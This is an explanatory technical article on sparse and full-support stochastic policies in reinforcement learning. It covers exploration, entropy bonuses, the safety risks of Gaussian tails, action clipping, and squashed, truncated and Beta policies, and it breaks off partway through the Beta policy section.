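# Sparse and full-support stochastic policies in reinforcement learning: what is gained and lost by giving some actions zero probability

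## Policies, support and the reasons for acting at random

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make decisions by trial and error, using the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick those actions. Many policies are stochastic, meaning that they draw each action at random, with probabilities that depend on the situation. A full-support policy gives every available action a probability above zero. A sparse policy chooses at random among some of the actions and gives the rest a probability of exactly zero. Researchers disagree about which is better, because the choice affects how safely a program behaves while it learns and what it can find out.

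### States, actions and values

The program, or agent, acts on an environment in steps. At each step it observes a state $s$ (the relevant facts of the current situation), takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a new state. For example, a delivery robot in an office building might reach a junction where its possible actions are to take the main corridor, a side corridor or an open staircase. Its reward is minus the number of minutes the trip takes, with a very large penalty for a fall.

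A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a robot that moves left, down, right or up with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to one action in each state and 0 to the others.

The agent's aim is a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less: a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. The action value measures how good a single choice is on that scale:

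$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

The value of an action $a$ in state $s$ is the total reward to expect from taking $a$ and following the policy afterwards. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any problem with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can see the full state, has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. If part of the state is hidden, random policies can do provably better. An agent that can see the full state and knows the true values could take the best action every time, so the reason to act at random is mostly that the agent does not yet know those values.

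When actions are numbers on a continuous scale, such as steering angles or drug doses, the policy is a probability density, a curve whose area over a range gives the probability of choosing an action in that range. Any single value has probability zero under such a curve, so for continuous actions we use "zero probability" to mean that the density is zero across a whole region and the policy never draws an action from it.

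### Support and tails

A policy's support in a given state is the set of actions to which it gives non-zero probability, or non-zero density. *q-Exponential Family For Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) compared continuous policies that differ mainly in how fast their density falls away from the centre. In the table, $\mu$ is the centre of the curve and $\sigma$ is its spread.

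| Kind of policy | Example, up to a constant | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | q-Gaussian with $q=0$: $\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$ | An interval around $\mu$ that moves and widens with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ |
| Bounded | Beta: $a^{\alpha-1}(1-a)^{\beta-1}$ for $0<a<1$ | A fixed interval |
| Gaussian | $\exp\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$ | Every real number, with thin tails |
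| Heavy-tailed | Student's t: $\left(1+\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$ | Every real number, with thick tails |

The designer of a Beta policy fixes its bounds in advance, and every action between them remains possible. In a sparse policy, which actions get zero probability depends on quantities that training adjusts.

The Gaussian and Student's t both have full support, but they give very different probabilities to actions far from the centre. About one in 1.7 million samples from a Gaussian falls more than five times the scale parameter from the centre. For Student's t with $\nu = 1$, the heaviest-tailed version in common use, about one in eight does.

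### Exploration and exploitation

Suppose the main corridor always takes the robot ten minutes. The side corridor takes six on most days, but the robot has tried it only once, when a trolley blocked the way and the trip took fifteen. A robot that always exploits, meaning that it takes whichever action looks best so far, will never try the side corridor again and so never learn that it is usually faster. Exploration means taking an option that looks worse in order to learn more about it. Here, a second try would add about five minutes at worst and might save four on nearly every later trip.

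Trying other actions helps only if the agent can use what it learns on later trips. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* points out that an agent with a single chance should take the action it currently believes to be best. The staircase is different because, if a fall destroys the robot, there are no later trips on which to use what it learned.

The simplest exploration rule, ε-greedy, does not make this distinction. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent takes the action it estimates to be best, and otherwise it picks uniformly from all of them. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the robot heads for the stairs on one decision in thirty, for as long as it follows the rule.

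### Policy gradients, entropy and softmax

Many methods adjust the policy directly. They write it as a function with parameters $\theta$, often the weights of a neural network, and change those parameters in whatever direction raises the expected total reward $J$. The policy gradient theorem supplies the direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

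The agent draws actions from its policy, and each draw shifts the parameters to make that action more likely, in proportion to the action's value. Implementations usually subtract the state's average value first, so that better-than-average actions gain probability and worse ones lose it. If a Gaussian policy centred on 0 draws the action 2 and the result is good, the centre moves towards 2.

An action that the policy never draws adds nothing to this estimate, however good the action might be. Most such methods explore mainly through the policy's own randomness, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and this randomness tends to shrink as training shifts probability towards actions that have led to high reward. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) report the same decline in language model training,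 where many policy gradient algorithms leave the model less and less able to explore.

The usual remedy is to pay the agent for staying random. Shannon entropy measures how random a policy is:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. For the four-direction robot above, it is 1.28, and the maximum is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. An entropy bonus adds $\tau\mathcal{H}$ to the reward at each step, where the temperature $\tau$ sets the weight of entropy relative to the original reward.

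If the action values stay fixed, a line of calculus gives the best policy under this bonus. Maximising $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) + \tau\mathcal{H}$, with the probabilities summing to one, requires $Q(s,a) - \tau\ln\pi(a \mid s)$ to be the same for every action, and so

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q(s,b)/\tau)}$$

This is the softmax policy: each action's probability grows exponentially with its value, and a lower temperature sharpens the preference for the best. No action ever reaches zero. The slope of $-\pi\ln\pi$ becomes infinite as $\pi$ approaches zero, so the first sliver of probability on any action, however poor, earns more in bonus than it loses in reward. (Some members of the wider Tsallis family of entropies lack that infinite slope, and under them the best policy can be sparse.)

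In a table of softmax probabilities at temperature 1, Murphy rounds the probability of the worse of two actions, with estimated values 1 and 9, to 0.00. The unrounded probability is about one in three thousand, so a machine that faced this choice a thousand times a day would take the worse action about once every three days.

The bonus also does not direct the search towards better actions. *SAGE* (2026) works out the corresponding optimum for language-model training and finds that the bonus only rescales how sharp the policy is, without steering it towards any particular outputs. For a Gaussian policy with separate parameters for centre and spread, *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the bonus acts only on the spread, so it widens the search equally towards good and bad actions.

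### What randomness does besides exploring

The familiar reason for using a random policy is to try actions of unknown value, but randomness also makes the optimisation itself easier. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) separated the two effects using a five-by-five grid with a lesser reward in one corner and the best reward in another. They computed the policy gradient exactly from the known rules of the grid, so there was nothing left to discover by sampling. About a quarter of random starting points still led to the lesser reward, but none did when they added an entropy bonus and gradually removed it during training. A valley of poor policies separated the two solutions. A more random policy's score averages over more actions, which smoothed the valley into a slope the optimiser could climb.

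The effect varied across simulated robot control tasks. On two walking tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, policies trained with a wider Gaussian ended with two to eight times the mean reward of policies trained with a narrow one. On a third task, HalfCheetah, the final mean reward was about the same for every width.

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, go further and argue that the field often mislabels this need for randomness as exploration. In their example, a car must cross a hill to reach a deeper valley. A heavier bonus eventually leaves the objective with a single peak, but it also moves that peak away from the policy that earns the most reward. Smoothing seems to me a weaker argument for full support than exploration is, since a policy spread over a limited range also averages over neighbouring actions. Ahmed and colleagues did not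 test this, because they used only softmax and Gaussian policies.

Randomness is also useful when several actions are nearly equally good. In Murphy's table, two actions have estimated values of 4.90 and 5.10, which then change slightly to 5.05 and 4.95. An ε-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ goes from taking the first action 5% of the time to 95%. The softmax policy goes only from 45% to 53%, so small errors in the estimates do little harm. This benefit requires randomness only among the best, nearly equal actions, and a sparse policy can provide that as well as a full-support one.

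### Where the data come from

The effect of giving an action zero probability depends on where the agent's data comes from. An on-policy method learns only from actions drawn from its current policy. An off-policy method can learn from actions from any source, such as older versions of the policy or a human demonstrator. Offline learning is the extreme case, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions, such as one from a hospital, and makes no new trials. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the data.

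Learning from someone else's actions often means comparing two policies, and the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. Suppose a target policy gives two actions probability 0.5 each, and the policy in training always takes the first. If $p$ is the trained policy and $q$ is the target (the reverse direction), the divergence is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If $p$ is the target and $q$ is the trained policy (the forward direction), it is infinite, because the target uses an action to which the trained policy gives zero probability. The reverse divergence can therefore stay finite when the trained policy omits some of the target's actions. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, minimises the reverse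 form against a softmax target. *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a problem with the forward form in offline learning. A sparse policy, unlike a Gaussian, may give a recorded action zero density, and the logarithm in the training formula then has no finite value.

The policy that gathers data can differ from the one finally used. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train with random noise and switch it off at the end, because real applications often require a deterministic policy for reliability, safety and traceability. Some algorithms keep two policies throughout. Greedy Actor-Critic, one of the algorithms Zhu and colleagues tested, uses a more random policy to propose actions and another that learns from the best proposals. Falls in a simulator do no damage, so a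 robot can use a full-support policy there and a narrow-support policy in a real building.

Excluding an action now also differs from excluding it permanently, as a hand-written ban on the staircase is designed to do. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) uses a coefficient to control how far an action's value may lie below the best before its probability drops to zero. Raising the coefficient can readmit actions, and so can revising the estimates of their value. But if the robot learns on-policy from a simple table of values and has dropped the side corridor, it collects no new data about that corridor, so its estimate stays at fifteen minutes.

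### The dispute

One view is that an agent must be able to try every action, because an action with zero probability might be the best one and the agent would have no way to find out. For problems small enough to store in a table, standard convergence proofs require the agent to keep visiting every combination of state and action. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies* (2022) calls the corresponding assumption, that every action has positive probability, "persistent exploration". It also says that full support may not be enough in practice, because a Gaussian policy mostly acts close to its mean and can settle on a decoy goal. It proposes policies with heavier tails, which give more probability to actions far from the mean.

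Others argue that some actions should never be tried, and that an agent needs randomness only among the good ones. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes* presents the ability to give non-optimal actions exactly zero probability as an advantage over softmax. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a q-Gaussian with finite support may ease the safety concerns raised by a Gaussian's infinite support.

Much of the disagreement is about how the agent knows that an action is bad before trying it. A softmax policy makes the staircase a rare choice only once the estimated values are right; a robot that starts with equal estimates heads for the stairs one time in three. A sparse policy based on learned values has the same problem at the start, and it can later rule out a good action after one unlucky trial. If the building plans already mark the staircase, the robot loses nothing by ruling it out. The side corridor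 also looked bad, but only because of a single blocked trip, so ruling it out could eliminate a good route.

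## How a Gaussian policy comes to take unsafe actions

When actions are numbers, such as motor torques or drug doses, most policy gradient methods use a Gaussian policy. Such a policy can take a dangerous action because a single draw lands far from the mean, or because training has moved the mean to an extreme value. Clipping every action to an allowed range removes the far draws, but it can make the mean more likely to drift.

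### What moves the centre and the spread

In each state, the policy has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and it draws an action from the density

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

(The $\pi$ under the square root is the ordinary number.) The policy gradient needs the slope of the logarithm of this density in each parameter:

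$$\frac{\partial \ln \pi}{\partial \mu} = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln \pi}{\partial \sigma} = \frac{(a-\mu)^2-\sigma^2}{\sigma^3}$$

A good draw pulls the mean towards itself. It also widens the policy if it fell more than one standard deviation from the mean, and narrows it if it fell closer. A bad draw has the opposite effect on both the mean and the width.

Actions drawn far from the mean have much larger effects than those drawn near it. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a draw of 0.25 gives slopes of 1 for the mean and −1.5 for the spread, while a draw of 1.5 gives slopes of 6 and 16. If both actions earn the same above-average reward, the distant one moves the mean six times as far and widens the policy, while the near one narrows it.

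### Rare draws over many decisions

A Gaussian policy rarely samples an action far from its mean, but a controller samples so often that such actions still occur. A robot arm with six joints that samples a torque for each joint 50 times a second makes 1.08 million draws in an hour. On average, about 2,900 of them fall more than three standard deviations from the mean, 68 more than four, and 0.6 more than five. If torques more than five standard deviations from the mean are harmful, the chance of at least one harmful draw is about 46% in an hour and over 99% in an eight-hour shift.

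Decisions about drugs are less frequent, but each one matters more. Suppose a program adjusts a patient's dose, the ideal deviation from the standard dose is 0, and a deviation of more than 1.5 units in either direction does harm. The policy has learned the right mean and has a standard deviation of 0.447, so harm begins about 3.36 standard deviations out. Writing $\Phi$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below a given value, the chance of harm in one decision is

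$$p = 2\left(1-\Phi\left(\tfrac{1.5}{0.447}\right)\right) \approx 0.0008$$

and the chance of at least one harmful dose in 1,000 independent decisions is $1-(1-p)^{1000}$, or about 55%. Li, Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *Quasi-optimal Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions*, object to Gaussian policies in medicine for this reason. A q-Gaussian with $q=0$ and the same standard deviation would never deviate by more than 1 unit.

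The simplest remedy is a narrower Gaussian. Because the tails are thin, cutting the standard deviation from 0.447 to 0.34 lowers the risk over 1,000 decisions from 55% to about 1%. However, the policy then tries a smaller range of doses and learns less about doses outside that range.

Narrowing also protects the patient only while the mean is right. If the mean is wrong by 0.5 units, the narrower policy gives a harmful dose about once in 600 decisions, and the risk of at least one in 1,000 decisions is back above 80%. An error in the mean can also make the q-Gaussian unsafe, because its range moves with its mean. An error of 0.5 puts the edge of that range exactly where harm begins, and any larger error makes harmful doses possible.

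### What clipping does to the learning signal

Most continuous control tasks limit the action, usually by clipping it. If a motor accepts torques between −1 and 1 and the policy samples 1.7, the software sends 1. Clipping removes the danger of a sample far from the mean when the limits themselves are safe, but a motor's physical limit may be well above the torque that is safe in a particular posture.

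Clipping also changes what the policy learns from. The environment receives the clipped action, while the training formula uses the original draw. Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017), in *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this mismatch biases the gradient, meaning that the estimate is wrong even when averaged over unlimited data. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, restate the derivation for an action range from $-h$ to $h$. For each draw $a$, the correct estimate and the one that training computes are

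$$g = Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln\pi(a \mid s), \qquad g' = Q(s,\text{clip}(a))\,\nabla_\theta \ln\pi(a \mid s)$$

The two agree whenever the draw falls inside the range. Subtracting their averages therefore leaves only the tails:

$$\mathbb{E}[g'] - \mathbb{E}[g] = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\int_{-\infty}^{-h}\pi\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi\,\big[Q(s,-h)-Q(s,a)\big]\,da + \int_{h}^{\infty}\pi\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi\,\big[Q(s,h)-Q(s,a)\big]\,da\right]$$

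Both integrals are zero if the policy never draws an action outside the range, which is the main argument for policies with built-in bounds.

Whether the integrals are zero for a Gaussian depends on what $Q(s,a)$ means when $a$ is out of range. If $Q(s,3)$ is the value of applying a torque of 3 to an imaginary motor with no limits, the usual estimate is biased. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) instead treats clipping as part of the environment. A draw of 3 then has the same consequences as a draw of 1, so $Q(s,3) = Q(s,1)$, the terms in square brackets are zero and the usual estimate is unbiased. This reading suits training better because the aim is to perform well with the real motor.

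The usual estimate is still noisier than it needs to be. With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.5$, draws of 1.2 and 3 both send a torque of 1 to the motor, but the derivatives of $\ln\pi(a \mid s)$ with respect to $\mu$ are 4.8 and 12. The size of the update therefore depends on a difference that had no effect on the outcome. For any draw above the upper limit, Fujita and Maeda replaced $\ln\pi(a \mid s)$ with the logarithm of the total probability of exceeding that limit, and they treated the lower limit the same way. They proved that this lowers the variance of the estimate without changing its average, and it generally improved results on simulated control tasks.

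### How the mean and spread drift outward

The mean can drift beyond the limits even when the gradient is exactly right. Suppose full torque is the best action in some state. With the mean at the limit, half of the draws give less than full torque. Moving the mean two standard deviations past the limit makes 98% of draws give full torque. Moving it further still helps a little, so a correct gradient keeps pushing the mean outward, but more and more weakly.

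In *Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control*, Lee, Kim and colleagues describe how this process can reinforce itself in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm. Clipping makes actions at the limits common in the training data. If these actions earn a reasonable reward, the updates make them more probable, the mean moves outward, and the next batch contains fewer moderate actions to compare them with. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task with limits of −1 and 1, the mean of a trained policy reached an absolute value of 3 to 5.

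The spread can be part of the same loop. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wider policy draws more out-of-range actions, and that the slope for $\sigma$ grows with the square of their distance from the mean, although the robot never performs them. These large slopes widen the policy further if the draws earn above-average rewards and narrow it if they earn less than average, so the loop continues only if actions at the limit at least seem good.

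Liu and colleagues attribute the drift to bias, but the gradient they analyse does not clearly cause the drift. It uses the clipped action in the log-density as well as in the value. This makes it biased even by Fujita and Maeda's account, because the slope of the log-density at the limit differs from its average slope over the draws beyond the limit. But when the limit action is good, this error makes the gradient push the mean outward less. A better explanation seems to be that the policy earns more reward when it reaches the limit more reliably.

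Once the mean is far outside the range, the standard deviation has little effect on which actions the policy takes. With a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a limit of 1, only one draw in about 32,000 falls inside the range. Nearly all the others produce the same action, even though the policy formally has full support. The data therefore contain almost nothing that could move the mean back or show whether a smaller standard deviation would help. Lee and colleagues found that the standard deviation stopped shrinking normally in tasks where policies used many limit actions.

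### The pile-up at the limits

Even without any drift, clipping changes the shape of the policy. All the probability beyond a limit lands on the limit itself, so the total probability of a limit action is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-h-\mu}{\sigma}\right) + 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The table works this out for limits of −1 and 1.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Exactly −1 | Between the limits | Exactly 1 |
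|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 95.4% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 15.9% | 68.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.003% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.003% | 99.997% |

In the first row, the designer presumably meant extreme actions to be the least likely. The pile-up raises the chance that the policy chooses a torque between 0.99 and 1 from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 42. A large initial spread, which designers often choose to encourage exploration, makes the distortion worse, as the second row shows.

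Lee and colleagues measured how often trained policies chose actions with an absolute value above 0.99. The share was roughly 10–30% on five simulated movement tasks and near 50% on four tasks with 38 or 61 action dimensions. On two tasks that require an arm to reach or push something precisely, the share fell almost to zero during training, so a Gaussian policy can learn to stop choosing extreme actions when a task rewards precision. The share was about the same with Fujita and Maeda's lower-variance gradient as with ordinary PPO, which suggests that noisy gradients are not the main cause of these extreme actions.

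Lee and colleagues tested whether limit actions do harm by raising their share with an entropy bonus and, in another experiment, by restricting the policy to the two limits. Rewards tended to fall as the share rose. This pattern was weaker or reversed for Hopper and for Swimmer, a snake-like robot that may need large movements to go forward. Extreme actions can therefore suit a task, at least where the simulator does not penalize wear or breakage.

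The appendix to *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* illustrates the pile-up with a Gaussian policy trained offline for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. Clipping left so much probability on the action limits that the paper compares the policy to a bang-bang controller, which switches between extremes. The paper describes the resulting actions as unsafe, but the example shows only that they were extreme, because a simulated runner cannot damage its joints.

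Liu and colleagues provide evidence closer to real hardware, from a four-legged robot trained in simulation to ride a skateboard. They checked each policy's torques in simulation before trying it on the robot. Two methods with Gaussian policies produced such large torques that the team counted them as complete failures on all six kinds of test. One of these was the team's own system with a Gaussian policy in place of its Beta policy. With the Beta policy, whose actions cannot leave a fixed range, the system succeeded in 60–100% of real-world trials, depending on the terrain. However, the Gaussian versions also never learned to skateboard, so the experiment does not show whether the large torques came from the Gaussian's tails or from the failure to learn.

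### Training with noise and deploying the mean

A defender of Gaussian policies can reply that the randomness is only for training. Once training ends, the program can take the mean action $\mu$ every time, so the calculations about rare draws no longer apply. If training took place in a simulator, draws far from the mean did no real harm there either.

There is theory to support this practice. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, study policies that add noise of a fixed size to a deterministic action, then switch the noise off. The basic reason it can work is visible in a single decision. Suppose the reward $r(a)$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the action, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Then adding the noise changes the expected reward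 by a limited amount:

$$\big|\,r(\mu) - \mathbb{E}[r(\mu+\varepsilon)]\,\big| \le L\,\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\| \le L\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

Let $\mu_N$ be the best mean when noise is present and $\mu_D$ the best action without noise. Switching the noise off after training changes the reward of $\mu_N$ by at most $L\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and the same bound applies to $\mu_D$. Since $\mu_N$ does at least as well as $\mu_D$ under noise, it follows that

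$$r(\mu_D) - r(\mu_N) \le 2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

Less noise brings the deployed action closer to the best one, but it slows learning and can leave the policy stuck at a poor solution. Montenegro and colleagues analyze this trade-off for sequences of decisions and show how to choose the noise level.

The guarantee depends on rewards changing gradually with the action, so it is weakest where safety matters most. If the reward drops from 1 to −100 as a dose rises from 1.50 to 1.51, then $L$ is at least 10,100, and with $\sigma = 0.447$ the bound on the loss exceeds 9,000. The theory also assumes that every real number is a valid action and that the noise level stays fixed. Practitioners commonly clip actions and learn the noise level during training, and Montenegro and colleagues note that learning it breaks the known guarantees on how much data basic policy gradient methods need.

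The smoothing from randomness helped the optimiser in Ahmed and colleagues' grid, but it can also hide the best policy. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the example of a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, whose best policy sits on a narrow spike. Smoothing flattens the spike, so training has little to guide it there. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) notes that more noise also makes the gradients more erratic.

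Deploying the mean action has given mixed results in experiments. Petrazzini and Antonelo trained five Gaussian agents on each of two simulated tasks and tested each agent for 100 episodes, both with random draws from the policy and with the mean action. In a lunar landing task, the mean action scored slightly higher on average, 225.7 against 219.0. In a car racing task, it averaged only 370.4, against 890.5 for random draws, and the cars failed to follow the track.

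Clipping may explain part of the gap in the racing task, where Petrazzini and Antonelo observed that many draws fell outside the valid range. Suppose the mean steering action is 1.5, the standard deviation is 1 and the limit is 1. With noise and clipping, the car's average action is about 0.80. Without noise, it is always 1, a sharper turn than the policy made on average in training. Clipping cannot be the whole explanation, because agents with Beta policies also did worse with the mean. They averaged 816.1 with it, while every one scored above 900 with random draws.

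If the mean has drifted past the action limit, removing the noise leaves a policy that applies the limit action every time. For example, this happens when the mean is 3 and the limit is 1. Anyone who plans to deploy the mean therefore needs to check where it lies and test the noise-free policy separately, since a good training score does not show that it works.

Switching off the noise after training doesn't prevent harm when the training itself happens on patients or fragile machines. If each decision has a 0.0008 probability of producing a harmful dose, a dosing program that learned from 100,000 real decisions would give about 80 harmful doses during training. Adding noise to the policy's parameters once per trial, which Montenegro and colleagues also study, would mean far fewer random draws, but a bad draw would affect every decision in that trial.

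A limit on average harm also doesn't rule out individual harmful actions. In their later work on constraints, Montenegro and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training with noise can converge to the best deterministic policy that keeps expected costs below set thresholds. This guarantee covers the policy at the end of training, not the trials during it. An expected cost is also an average, so a threshold of one harmful dose per 1,000 decisions would allow the Gaussian dosing policy above, which gives about 0.8 per 1,000.

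## Keeping actions inside a fixed range: squashed, truncated and Beta policies

A bounded policy draws actions only from the allowed range, so it doesn't need clipping, which corrects out-of-range actions after they are drawn. Designers usually build such a policy by squashing a Gaussian, cutting off its tails or using a Beta distribution. A more recent method, Geometric Action Control, builds each action from a direction and a length. The formulas below use a range of −1 to 1.

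### Squashing a Gaussian with tanh

Soft Actor-Critic normally uses a squashed Gaussian. The policy draws a number $u$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the agent takes the action $a = \tanh(u)$. The tanh function rises from −1 to 1 without reaching either. For example, a draw of 0.5 becomes 0.46 and a draw of 3 becomes 0.995.

Near the limits, tanh squeezes a wide stretch of $u$ into a narrow stretch of $a$, which raises the density there. The slope of tanh at $u$ is $1-\tanh^2(u)$, so the Gaussian density $p(u \mid s)$ has to be divided by that slope:

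$$\ln \pi(a \mid s) = \ln p(u \mid s) - \ln\left(1-\tanh^2(u)\right)$$

This correction changes how an entropy bonus works. With an ordinary Gaussian, the bonus does nothing to stop the mean from drifting outward. The entropy of a squashed Gaussian falls as the mean moves outward, because more draws crowd against the limit:

$$\mathcal{H}(a) = \mathcal{H}(u) + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1-\tanh^2(u)\right)\right]$$

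The derivative of this expression with respect to $\mu$ is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh(u)]$, which approaches −2 near the upper limit. The bonus therefore keeps pulling the mean back towards the middle.

The pull of the reward, by contrast, weakens near the limits. Soft Actor-Critic computes the action as $\tanh(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and backpropagates the slope of a learned value estimate through the action to the policy's parameters. Tanh multiplies this pathwise gradient by $1-a^2$, which is 0.19 at an action of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. Suppose the estimated value rises by 10 per unit of action and the temperature is 0.2. For a narrow policy, the pulls of the reward and the entropy bonus balance when $10(1-a^2) = 0.4a$, at an action of about 0.98, so the policy settles just short of full torque even if full torque is best.

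Lin (2025), in *Beyond Distributions*, measured how often this fading occurs. In a trained Soft Actor-Critic policy for HalfCheetah, 46.4% of draws fell where the slope of tanh was below 0.05, giving actions beyond about ±0.975. Lin adds that the algorithm remains highly successful in practice, so the faded gradient makes learning less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

PPO and similar methods instead use the slope of $\ln\pi$ with respect to $\mu$. For a given action the correction term does not depend on $\mu$, so this slope is $(u-\mu)/\sigma^2$, as for an ordinary Gaussian, with no factor of $1-a^2$. However, draws of $u$ far from zero in the same direction still produce almost identical actions, so the data give little information about which way to move the mean.

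A squashed Gaussian also changes shape as it widens. With a mean of 0, its density has one peak in the middle until $\sigma$ reaches about 0.71, and a peak near each limit beyond that.

### Cutting off the tails

A truncated Gaussian keeps the bell shape inside the range, sets the density outside it to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad Z = \Phi\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{-1-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

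The normalising constant $Z$ is the share of the original Gaussian's probability that lies inside the range. To draw an action, a program picks a random percentile between those of the two limits and returns the Gaussian's value at that percentile.

Because $Z$ depends on $\mu$, it changes the gradient. The slope becomes

$$\frac{\partial \ln\pi}{\partial\mu} = \frac{a-m}{\sigma^2}$$

where $m$ is the average of the truncated distribution. *Notes on Uniform Policy Score Bounds and Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) derives the same result for actions with several dimensions. The difference can reverse an update. With $\mu = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, the average $m$ is 0.72. If a draw of 0.8 turns out well, the correct formula raises $\mu$, while the ordinary Gaussian formula lowers it.

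*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) reports that earlier work used the untruncated formulas as an approximation, which severely degraded performance. Exact formulas exist when each action dimension has its own interval and its own independent Gaussian. For more complicated sets of allowed actions, $Z$ generally has no simple formula, and Stolz and colleagues developed approximations.

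Truncation makes it hard for a policy to apply the limit action consistently. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a clipped Gaussian applies full torque almost every time, while a truncated one averages 0.89. To raise that average to 0.99 with the same $\sigma$, training would have to push $\mu$ to about 26, where $Z$ is too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic to represent and a program has to work with its logarithm. Shrinking $\sigma$ is easier, since a policy with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.0125$ has the same average.

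### One Gaussian under three treatments

37% of draws from a Gaussian with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.3 exceed the upper limit of 1. The table compares the effects of clipping, truncating and squashing this distribution.

| Treatment | Median action | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 0.90 | 50% | 38% | 37% |
| Truncation | 0.76 | 21% | 2.0% | 0 |
| Squashing | 0.72 | 2.8% | 3 in a billion | 0 |
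| Squashing, with the mean of $u$ raised to 1.47 | 0.90 | 50% | 0.005% | 0 |

Truncation spreads the excess 37% of probability over the whole range in proportion to the existing density, so little of it lands near the limit. Squashing appears to keep actions much farther from the limit, but mostly because tanh maps a mean of 0.9 to an action of 0.72.

The last row corrects for that by putting the median action back at 0.9. Tanh is so flat there that it shrinks the local spread from 0.3 to about 0.06. Restoring a local spread of 0.3 would require a $\sigma$ of about 1.58, and then 23% of actions would exceed 0.99. A squashed policy never gives exactly 1, but a wide one can still put many of its actions very close to 1.

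### The Beta policy

A Beta policy starts from a distribution that has no tails to remove. In each state, a neural network outputs two positive shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The policy draws $z$ between 0 and 1 and stretches it to the action range with $a = 2z-1$. The density is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\,\Gamma(\beta)}\,z^{\alpha-1}(1-z)^{\beta-1}, \qquad z = \frac{a+1}{2}$$

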